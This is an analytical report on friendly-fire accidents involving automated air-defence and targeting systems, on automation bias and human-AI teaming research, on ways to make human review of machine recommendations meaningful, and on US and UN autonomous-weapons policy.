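Investigators should judge each decision by the time available for it. If an operator had ten seconds, they could ask whether that person checked the altitude on the console or passed on a colleague's doubt, but they should not expect the operator to have reconstructed the whole air picture. They should also check whether the time was really that short. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had more reason to hurry than the lead F-15 pilot in 1994, who had plenty of time because the helicopter was slow, but acted as though he had none.

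Operators should be judged on what they could reasonably have found out, not only on what they knew. Otherwise an officer could escape blame by never asking questions. But information on another ship or in another database should count against an operator only if the operator had a practical way to get it in time.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by replaying the recorded data to other trained crews without telling them how it ended. They would have to mix in real attacks, or the crews would guess that the right answer was to hold fire. If most crews hold fire where the original crew fired, the investigators have reason to look closely at the original crew's conduct. If most of them fire, the original crew probably did what its training and equipment had prepared it to do. That would not justify the shot, but the inquiry should then turn to the people who wrote the training, bought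 the equipment and knew about its faults, who had months or years to decide.

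## Would fewer human decisions mean fewer accidents?

If a person has only seconds to decide and mostly repeats a machine's conclusion, perhaps armed forces should remove that person from the decision. Johnson opposes this because he thinks machines lack the judgement that command requires. But people made or approved most of the fatal decisions in the accidents described so far, and ground combat has a similar record. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

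### Arkin's case for machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without fear or anger, and with sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It could also avoid scenario fulfilment, which Arkin thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* shootdown. Finally, it could report crimes by the soldiers around it, who might behave better as a result.

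The firing rule derived earlier shows why a robot could be more cautious than a soldier. If killing a friend is as bad as losing the soldier who has to decide, that soldier should fire when the chance of an attack is above 50%. If only a robot is at risk, and losing it is one-nineteenth as bad as killing a friend, the threshold rises to 95%. This is a strong argument for putting a robot at a checkpoint. The argument is much weaker for air defence, because a missile battery protects other people, who may die if an attacker gets through even if nobody is at the console.

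Much of Arkin's evidence concerns cruelty rather than mistakes. He cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, for example by kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot that never seeks revenge might prevent such abuse, but revenge played no apparent part in the Patriot or *Gettysburg* shootdowns. Removing anger would not prevent every atrocity either. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. An autonomous weapon would also have no reluctance to carry out an unlawful order.

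The *Vincennes* case only partly supports Arkin. A program that took the airliner's altitude directly from the radar would not have reported a false descent. But under the same standing order, it would still have labelled the airliner "assumed enemy", and that label may have mattered more than the reported descent. Automation can remove errors people make when passing on data, but not mistaken assumptions in its instructions.

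In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. But he expected machines to do better "not soon and not easily", in narrow situations and alongside soldiers. Engineers still had to find reliable ways to tell fighters from civilians and to recognise people who were out of the fight. He therefore supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, though he thought an outright ban was premature. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, which makes his forecast more plausible, but recognising a person does not establish what that person intends.

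### The minotaur forecast

*Minotaurs Not Centaurs* predicts that armies will end up with the reverse of Scharre's centaur. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body. In a minotaur team, an AI chooses targets and sets goals, while people do the physical work. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the mental work of war is easier to automate than the physical work. Software can already rank targets and plan routes, but robots struggle with mud, snow and rubble, and people still have to load guns and clear buildings. Officers may therefore be easier to replace than privates. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software assigns goods to the storage locations that will save the most time and tells workers what to fetch, and the workers could not find the goods without it.

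Soldiers might come to obey an AI without being ordered to. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows tactical information in a soldier's field of view, and has sought target-detection software for it. Such software could draw on drones and other soldiers' cameras, so it might have much better information than the person wearing the headset. Ignoring its advice would then endanger the whole squad, and Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to treat the advice as an order. They suspect this already happens with two automatic guns, the Phalanx on ships and a land system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, although US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement by the land system. This part of the forecast relies on automation bias. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that soldiers do not always defer, but none of those participants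 had spent months with a system that was nearly always right.

Sparrow and Henschke also think that giving AI some functions of command would help to prevent friendly fire. The *Gettysburg* case offers some support, because software could have gathered the scattered evidence that the jets were friendly and shown it to the captain at once. But much of that evidence would have come through the faulty IFF and Link 16, so the software would have needed to detect that these sources were unreliable, which the people on watch had not managed to do.

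Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about machines sending people to their deaths, though they concede that soldiers under human officers are in much the same position. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but that there is still something ethically wrong with such targeting. These are objections to machines having such power at all, so a better safety record would not answer them.

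### New situations and enemy tricks

The strongest practical objection to removing people is that wars rarely match the conditions designers planned for. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In 2003, Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air, and the Defense Science Board judged the system's software, displays and procedures poorly suited to those conditions. It recommended giving operators more control, although it accepted that a heavy attack would call for automation. A setting that works in one war can therefore be wrong for the next, and somebody has to recognise when it is. The problem may be growing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern machine learning into more kinds of situations than older autonomous weapons had to handle.

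A machine can also follow its rules and still have accidents. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars were never at fault but crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, because they did not anticipate other people's bad driving. The figure is long out of date, but a weapon system that meets every legal requirement in a test may similarly do badly among frightened civilians who do not behave as its designers expected.

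Enemies will create unfamiliar situations on purpose. Decoys fool people too, but crews differ in experience, so one crew may recognize a decoy that fools another. A decoy that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy until someone changes the software. Fighters could also protect themselves from Arkin's cautious robot by staying close to civilians, if it holds fire whenever it is unsure.

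### The same fault in every copy

Software can also repeat an innocent mistake. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a misclassification can go unnoticed in a model's training data and in its weights, the numbers it has learned. Every weapon that uses the model then has the same fault.

The average error rate does not capture this danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 crews face the same unusual situation, and each has an independent 1% chance of firing on friendly forces. On average there will be one accident, and the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand. Suppose the crews are then replaced with 100 copies of a program that has a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that this situation triggers. The average falls to 0.5 accidents, but there is a 99.5% chance of none and a 0.5% chance of 100. A government might reasonably prefer the crews,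 especially if 100 accidents on one day could start a war.

Human crews share faults too. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had all learned to trust the same system. Once someone finds a software fault, engineers may be able to correct every copy within days, while retraining hundreds of crews could take months. The danger from a software fault therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the first mistake and whether commanders can switch off the other copies before they repeat it.

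### One firefight in Afghanistan

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former US Army Ranger leader Ray Ramos argues for human judgement from personal experience. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos writes that he "still got it wrong" despite having air support, radios and elite soldiers.

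He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. A soldier can weigh the child's behaviour and the surroundings, whereas a computer, in his view, only compares pixel patterns with those it has learned. He argues that more data and computing power will not change this.

The firefight does not support that conclusion. It shows that a skilled person with good information can make a terrible mistake, which is closer to Arkin's argument than to Ramos's. Ramos grants that an AI system combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. But a machine that received only the reports he describes might well have fired too, since the reports all agreed. To show that human judgement is safer, he would need cases in which a person noticed something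 that a machine missed, and an estimate of how often this happens compared with the reverse. The example of the child is more relevant because it concerns context that sensors may not capture. But it is hypothetical, and the case of the girls with sickles shows that people also misread such scenes.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter. CNA similarly lists air defence among the settings where weapons will rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them. Yet the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *Gettysburg* accidents all involved aircraft. An empty sky makes an aircraft easier to detect but not necessarily easier to identify, because a radar return does not show who is on board.

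### People, machines and teams compared

Each side can make its case look stronger by choosing a favorable comparison. The law scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. In a reply, Marta Bo (2025) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. A fair test would compare the actual performance of people, machines and human-machine teams on the same task.

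Civilian researchers have run many such tests. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, the study expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results typically vary. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

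*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents find the studies, extract the data, and add new studies as they appear. The table compares the two analyses; a positive number means the team did better.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI |
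| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Newer kinds of AI have therefore not removed the problem. But the last figure is based on only 171 results, because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The results also vary widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work.

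In the 2024 analysis, teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (−0.27). Labelling a track as friendly or hostile is a choice of this kind. Teams did somewhat better than the better partner when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but this gain rested on 34 results and could have been due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer in the loop does.

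The team's performance depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the team beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people sorted bird photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time but people only 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

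The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers by overruling it. When there are two possible answers, overruling the machine raises accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. A machine that is right 73% of the time is wrong in 27% of cases, so the person has to pick out cases where errors are about twice as common as usual. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the person has to find cases where errors are more than ten times as common as usual.

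However, Vaccaro and colleagues note that a less accurate person may be worth keeping in the process if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. In an invented example, a machine working alone fires at 20 friendly aircraft and spares 20 attackers, while a team fires at five friends and spares 45 attackers. The machine makes 40 errors and the team 50, so the machine does better if both kinds of error are equally bad. But if firing at a friend is three times as bad as sparing an attacker, the team does less harm, with a score of 60 against the machine's 80.

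### Dividing the work instead

A machine can decide alone or a person can approve its answer, but they can also divide the task. In the 2026 update, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one. For example, a person who knows that a friendly aircraft has a broken radio can supply that fact while the machine tracks the aircraft's speed and height, and neither has to redo the other's work.

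People could also make fewer decisions at the moment of firing without making fewer overall. CNA argues that armed forces can make some critical judgements earlier, when people have more time, so that fewer remain to be made under fire. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, likewise wants the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching on an autonomous weapon. Under this approach, a machine might fire without final approval, but only in an area and against a kind of target that people had already examined.

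### Why counting accidents is not enough

The civilian experiments cannot show whether autonomous weapons have fewer accidents in war, and counts of real accidents do not settle the question either. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports official figures of 55 friendly-fire incidents in the US Army between September 2001 and March 2008. The number rose between 2004 and 2007, and experts suspected that the faster pace of operations and reliance on technology were the cause. But without the number of engagements, nobody can tell whether soldiers became more error-prone or fought more often.

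The share of casualties caused by friendly fire can mislead in a similar way. According to CNA, it was 17% for US forces in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. In a force with 100 casualties, that share would mean 17 from friendly fire and 83 from the enemy. If the enemy had caused only 17, the share would have been 50%, even though the soldiers had made the same mistakes.

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) reports two errors in 11 Patriot engagements in 2003. With so few engagements, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Showing that a weapon is very safe takes far more evidence. Even if it made no errors in 3,000 comparable engagements, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about one in 1,000.

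The engagements also have to be equally difficult. In the invented example below, commanders use autonomous weapons mostly at sea and human crews mostly in cities.

| | Wrong engagements by crews | Wrong engagements by autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 36 of 9,000 (0.4%) |
| City streets | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Total | 182 of 10,000 (1.8%) | 76 of 10,000 (0.8%) |

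The autonomous weapons are twice as likely as the crews to make a mistake in either place, yet their overall mistake rate is less than half the crews' rate. Someone comparing only overall rates in real data could easily conclude, wrongly, that the autonomous weapons are safer, because commanders sensibly send new weapons to the easiest places first, as CNA recommends.

CNA wants governments to compare rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It suggests that if the autonomous ones prove safer, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under Article 57. A fair comparison would also have to count the attackers that each kind of weapon let through, because a weapon can avoid friendly fire by never firing. Investigators could run the software beside human crews without connecting it to a launcher, record what it would have done with each track, and compare its choices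 with the crews'. They would learn most from exercises, where they know what every aircraft is, because in combat they may never learn the identity of an object that somebody shot down.

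## What reduces these errors?

A remedy has to match the failure it is meant to prevent. Shorter watches help an operator who has stopped looking at the screen, but they would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol and believed it. The most useful evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can make a machine fail on purpose and count how many people notice. Many of these experiments are small, however.

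### Training with machines that fail

Warning people about automation bias is easy but does not reliably prevent it. The earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed that warnings can fail to reduce omission errors. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested such training on professional aircrews. Neither the training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had a measurable effect. Johnson recommends training that stresses "meaningful human control" and builds a culture of "collective vigilance", but this may do no better unless it includes practice at catching mistakes.

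Experiencing software's mistakes seems to help more than being warned about them. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. People who had met wrong diagnoses during practice later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could be wrong. The practice reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

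Real failures are too rare to provide this practice. If a system mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator handles 200 tracks per shift, the operator will see one mistake every five shifts on average. If instructors add two false labels to each shift, that rises to 11 mistakes every five shifts. Airport scanners similarly insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. An air-defence unit would have to disconnect its launchers first, or use recorded data. Instructors should also count how often operators reject correct labels, because the crew may learn to distrust everything.

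In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, F-15 instructor pilot Hurley (2026) argues that pilots should train with loyal wingmen in the air. US Air Force officials described a plan in 2024 to do this training virtually, which would mean flying the drones less. Hurley objects because he thinks simulators cannot fully reproduce the friction and unexpected behaviour of real flight. He is probably right, which makes live flying better for discovering failures that nobody has thought of. Simulators are better for practising known failures, because they can break the IFF 20 times in an afternoon, which no commander would allow in a crowded sky.

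### Showing doubt, old data and broken sensors

A crew that knows only a system's overall accuracy cannot tell which of its answers to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with software that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the software's overall reliability, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and more often reversed their first response when it was not working. The result carries some weight because the participants were experienced pilots and the researchers measured what happened to the aircraft as well as what the pilots said about their trust.

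Marking doubtful labels can help a crew check more of a system's errors in the same time. In a hypothetical case, a system labels 100 tracks and gets ten wrong, and the crew has time to check 20. If the crew picks 20 at random, it will check two of the errors on average. If the system marks 20 labels as doubtful and eight of those are wrong, the crew can check eight of the ten errors.

However, a confidence figure reflects only the uncertainty that the software can calculate. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a figure based on those criteria might have been high. The display therefore also needs to show which sensors are working. As the earlier calculation about silent aircraft showed, "No IFF reply" means something quite different from "IFF not working since 18:00".

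Hurley wants drones to report a confidence level for each observation, along with the type of sensor, its location and the time it collected the data. The equivalent for a building in a target database is the date someone last confirmed its use. Hurley bases his proposal on design principles and does not measure its effect. Extra details take time to read, so a display for a crew with only seconds to decide might show just the one or two that would change the decision.

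### Answering before the machine does

People who see a machine's answer first may never form their own. One remedy is to make them commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of forcing people to think, on 199 people making choices about food with an AI's help. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an armed force that asks its operators which display they prefer may choose the wrong one.

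The military experiments provide less evidence about the effect of answering first than they seem to. Everyone in the aircraft test, including the West Point cadets, answered first, so there was no comparison group. People also answered first in the simulated drone missions by Holbrook and colleagues, but they still changed their answers in more than half of the cases where a guessing robot disagreed.

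Recording a person's first answer can help even if the person is less accurate than the machine. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Out of 100 cases | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

The person and the machine disagree in 34 cases, which include seven of the machine's ten errors. The machine is right in the other 27, so the person should not simply overrule it whenever they disagree. But the team can find most of the errors by gathering more information about those 34 cases. This suits a targeting cell, which may have hours, but an air-defence crew may have no time to answer twice. If the crew's first answer comes from the same faulty display, its mistakes will also be related to the machine's.

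### When explanations make things worse

A fluent explanation can make a machine's wrong answer more convincing, even though knowing the machine's reasons should help people spot a bad one. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of explanations using product reviews and questions from a law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

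The tasks were civilian, and explanations differ in how much they let a user check. Highlighting part of an image mostly shows where the software found its pattern. An explanation that reads "missile: steep descent, no IFF reply" gives a crew two facts it can question. If the crew knows that friendly aircraft have been losing their IFF, it can discount the missing reply. Designers should therefore keep an explanation only if tests show that it leads people to reject more of the machine's wrong answers without also rejecting more of its right ones.

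### A second check that is really separate

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. But if the second reviewer accepts the first one's conclusion without checking in half of the cases, 12% get past both. The 2001 aircrew study suggests this is a real danger, because professional crews were still prone to automation bias, as pilots flying alone were.

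Hiding the earlier conclusion from the reviewer is one way to keep a second check independent. A reviewer given only the coordinates and a recent image has to identify the place, instead of just agreeing with a database entry marked "naval base". Such a reviewer would have had a better chance of recognising the school at Minab.

A separate source of information also helps. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which depend on an aircraft's position and so still work when its IFF is broken. But battery crews must know where the corridors are, and an enemy who discovers one can fly down it. Commanders would have to change the corridors often and make sure every battery receives the changes.

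A second person must also be able to stop the shot in time. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, a radio call to stop shooting did not promptly lead to an order to do so. Crews could rehearse this by giving a junior member the decisive fact in an exercise and timing how long that fact takes to reach the person with the firing key.

### Slower tempo and fewer machines

Rest, which restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, treats lapses of attention and does nothing for a crew that is alert but misinformed.

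One way to reduce overload is to limit how many machines each person controls. Enemark notes in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that the US Air Force has envisaged up to five drones for each fighter. In the earlier fan-out example, a pilot who needed 12 seconds to instruct each drone once a minute had no time left with five. With three, the pilot would have 24 seconds a minute to look for trouble and fly the jet. No single number will suit every mission, because a drone that is circling quietly needs far less attention than one awaiting permission to fire.

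Designers could also limit how fast the AI works. Enemark objects that armed forces will not want to slow a system down when they are trying to act faster than an enemy. The objection is strong for an incoming missile, but it does not apply to a building that will still be there next week. If the 20 reviewers in the earlier example had to spend an hour on every target, they would finish 240 a day instead of 1,000. The other 760 would have to wait, and some of them might be missile launchers. A commander could therefore allow a faster review for moving weapons and require the full hour only for fixed sites.

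Some designers would shift work to the machine when the person is struggling. According to Enemark, the planned British-led Tempest fighter is to have helmet sensors that monitor the pilot's brain signals, so that the AI can take over if the pilot is overwhelmed or loses consciousness. This makes sense for keeping the aircraft in the air but would be dangerous for choosing targets, because the moments that overwhelm a pilot are often the unusual ones in which the machine is also most likely to be wrong.

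### Speeding up the pilot

Armed forces might try to make people faster if the machines cannot be slowed down. Air forces have long used drugs to keep pilots alert. The Royal Air Force issued an amphetamine during the Second World War, and the US Air Force later allowed another before switching to modafinil because of worries about impaired judgement and addiction. But Enemark doubts that alertness alone would be enough to supervise several drones.

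Enemark examines a radical idea, the brain-computer interface, which sits on the scalp or in the brain and passes signals between a person and a machine. A pilot could command a drone without moving a hand, and the drone could send data straight to the pilot's brain. Enemark grants that this might save lives if a pilot could cancel a mistaken strike sooner, but he still thinks air forces should avoid it.

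One of his reasons is that a captured pilot with an implant might still be able to call in an armed drone, so the enemy might kill the pilot or remove the device by force. The enemy could do the same to other captured pilots merely suspected of having implants. The danger would be smaller if the enemy could jam the link, or if the pilot's own side could switch it off and convince the enemy that it had. His other reason is harder to address through engineering. A pilot whose thoughts mix with the AI's output might feel at one with it, and then "overriding" the AI would no longer make sense to the pilot.

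This second danger is speculative, but the accidents give another reason to doubt that a brain interface would prevent such errors. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and their problem was incorrect information rather than slow reactions. If an interface had sent the same false symbol directly to their brains, they would only have made the same mistake sooner.

### Setting limits before anyone uses the system

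A restriction that commanders set in advance keeps working when the operator is tired or deceived. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) propose that human limits should determine how commanders deploy opaque systems, whose users cannot see how they get from inputs to outputs. By default, they would leave such a system switched off unless it clearly improves matters. They argue that a commander who only partly understands the system should confine it to a small area, a short period or cautious settings, and that one who does not understand it should not use it. If an officer lacks the judgement to make this decision, they would have a superior take the decision away from that officer.

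Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs down during the day. They argue that a commander should delegate to an opaque system only to avoid running out, and should finish the day close to zero, because having plenty left means having delegated too much. This rule would discourage lazy delegation, but it leaves no reserve. Nobody can predict a day's fighting exactly, so a commander who aims to finish at zero will run out early on perhaps half of all days. Exhausted people are also poor judges of their own exhaustion. A safer rule would keep some judgement back for surprises. Wood and Rebera's argument is philosophical, and they offer no data.

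Hurley gives the staff who plan air operations the task of dividing decisions between people and drones. They might let a drone supply data that helps to identify an aircraft, but leave people to decide whether to declare it hostile and whether to fire. If the drone lost its target and found it again, a person might have to confirm that it was the same one. Hurley adds that planners may withhold some decisions from the pilot, such as changing the time of an attack, and that the drone should then be able to override the pilot. This protects the plan from a confused pilot, but it also stops a pilot from changing the plan in response to something the planners did not know. For weapons, a safer rule would let the drone refuse an order to fire outside its limits, but never an order to stop.

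Johnson also wants policymakers to examine legal, ethical and safety questions before they deploy a system. He recommends designing systems with monitoring for errors, biases and enemy interference, regulating interfaces so they do not encourage groupthink or dehumanise the enemy, and teaching soldiers the benefits and risks of seeing machines as human. Most of this is sensible but general, and he does not rank the measures or estimate what each would achieve. His advice to keep people in the loop "as fail-safes" is hard to reconcile with his own warnings, because a fail-safe has to work when everything else has failed, and a person who has watched a reliable machine for months is least prepared to step in then.

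### What changed after Patriot and the *Gettysburg*

Keeping the launchers on standby, the first change after the loss of the Tornado, led to the second accident. The Defense Science Board later recommended more operator control, a repaired IFF system and safe corridors, which matched the failures well. But Hawley was still criticising the training of Patriot crews in 2017.

After the *Gettysburg* investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command said that the Navy had taken "appropriate accountability actions". Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, promised to learn from the accidents and spoke of "investing in our people". In the statement, the Navy announced no new exercise, no minimum time that a ship must spend with its group and no test that a watch must pass. The most specific remedy was to the IFF software, which the officer who spoke to reporters said the Navy had worked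 to correct.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest published version took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and controls that trained people can readily understand. It does not require a person to approve every shot, and it allows supervised weapons to fire by themselves if an operator can step in and stop them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That statement is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each action.

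The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire.

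Others see the update as an opportunity. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. That would matter for cases like Minab, where the missile worked as intended but people may have relied too heavily on planning software.

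Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would specify some of what the phrase requires, including ways to stop the system, monitoring data for operators and records of how the system selected targets. The draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Inquiries rarely examine near misses, so the register could show how often crews recover from the faults that sometimes kill people. The draft would give the Pentagon's testing office more work, but the Pentagon has this year proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

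In February 2023, the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding international commitments. Under the declaration, people who use military AI should have enough training to understand it and make informed judgements. The November 2023 version adds that this training should also mitigate the risk of automation bias. Automation bias is the right problem to address, but a government could satisfy the clause with a lecture, and that kind of remedy has the weakest evidence behind it.

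The UN talks have not yet produced any rules. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold further talks to develop them within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, so the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. All 128 parties must agree on any text, so each has a veto. Some observers want states to consider negotiating outside the UN framework instead.

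### Telling judgement from a signature

None of these texts includes a test that would distinguish an officer who examines a target from one who just presses "approve". Both officers leave the same entry in the log. A minimum review time would not distinguish them either, since an officer can wait 20 minutes without opening the file. The records that the Senate draft requires would show how the machine selected a target, but not necessarily what the officer looked at.

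Planted errors could provide a better test. Suppose an officer normally rejects 5% of recommendations, and testers secretly add ten wrong ones during an exercise. If the officer rejects at random at that rate, the chance of catching three or more is only about 1%, so an officer who catches six is almost certainly using some evidence. An officer who catches none may be approving everything or may lack the information to detect the errors. Testers can find out which by giving the officer a second source and repeating the test.

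A rule could require operators to catch at least a set share of the machine's mistakes and to reject no more than a set share of its good recommendations, when tested at the speed and workload commanders expect in war. Such a rule would be harder to enforce between countries than within one. A government can show a foreign inspector the button an operator has to press, but it will be reluctant to reveal how often its operators miss a mistake, because an enemy could use those figures to plan an attack.
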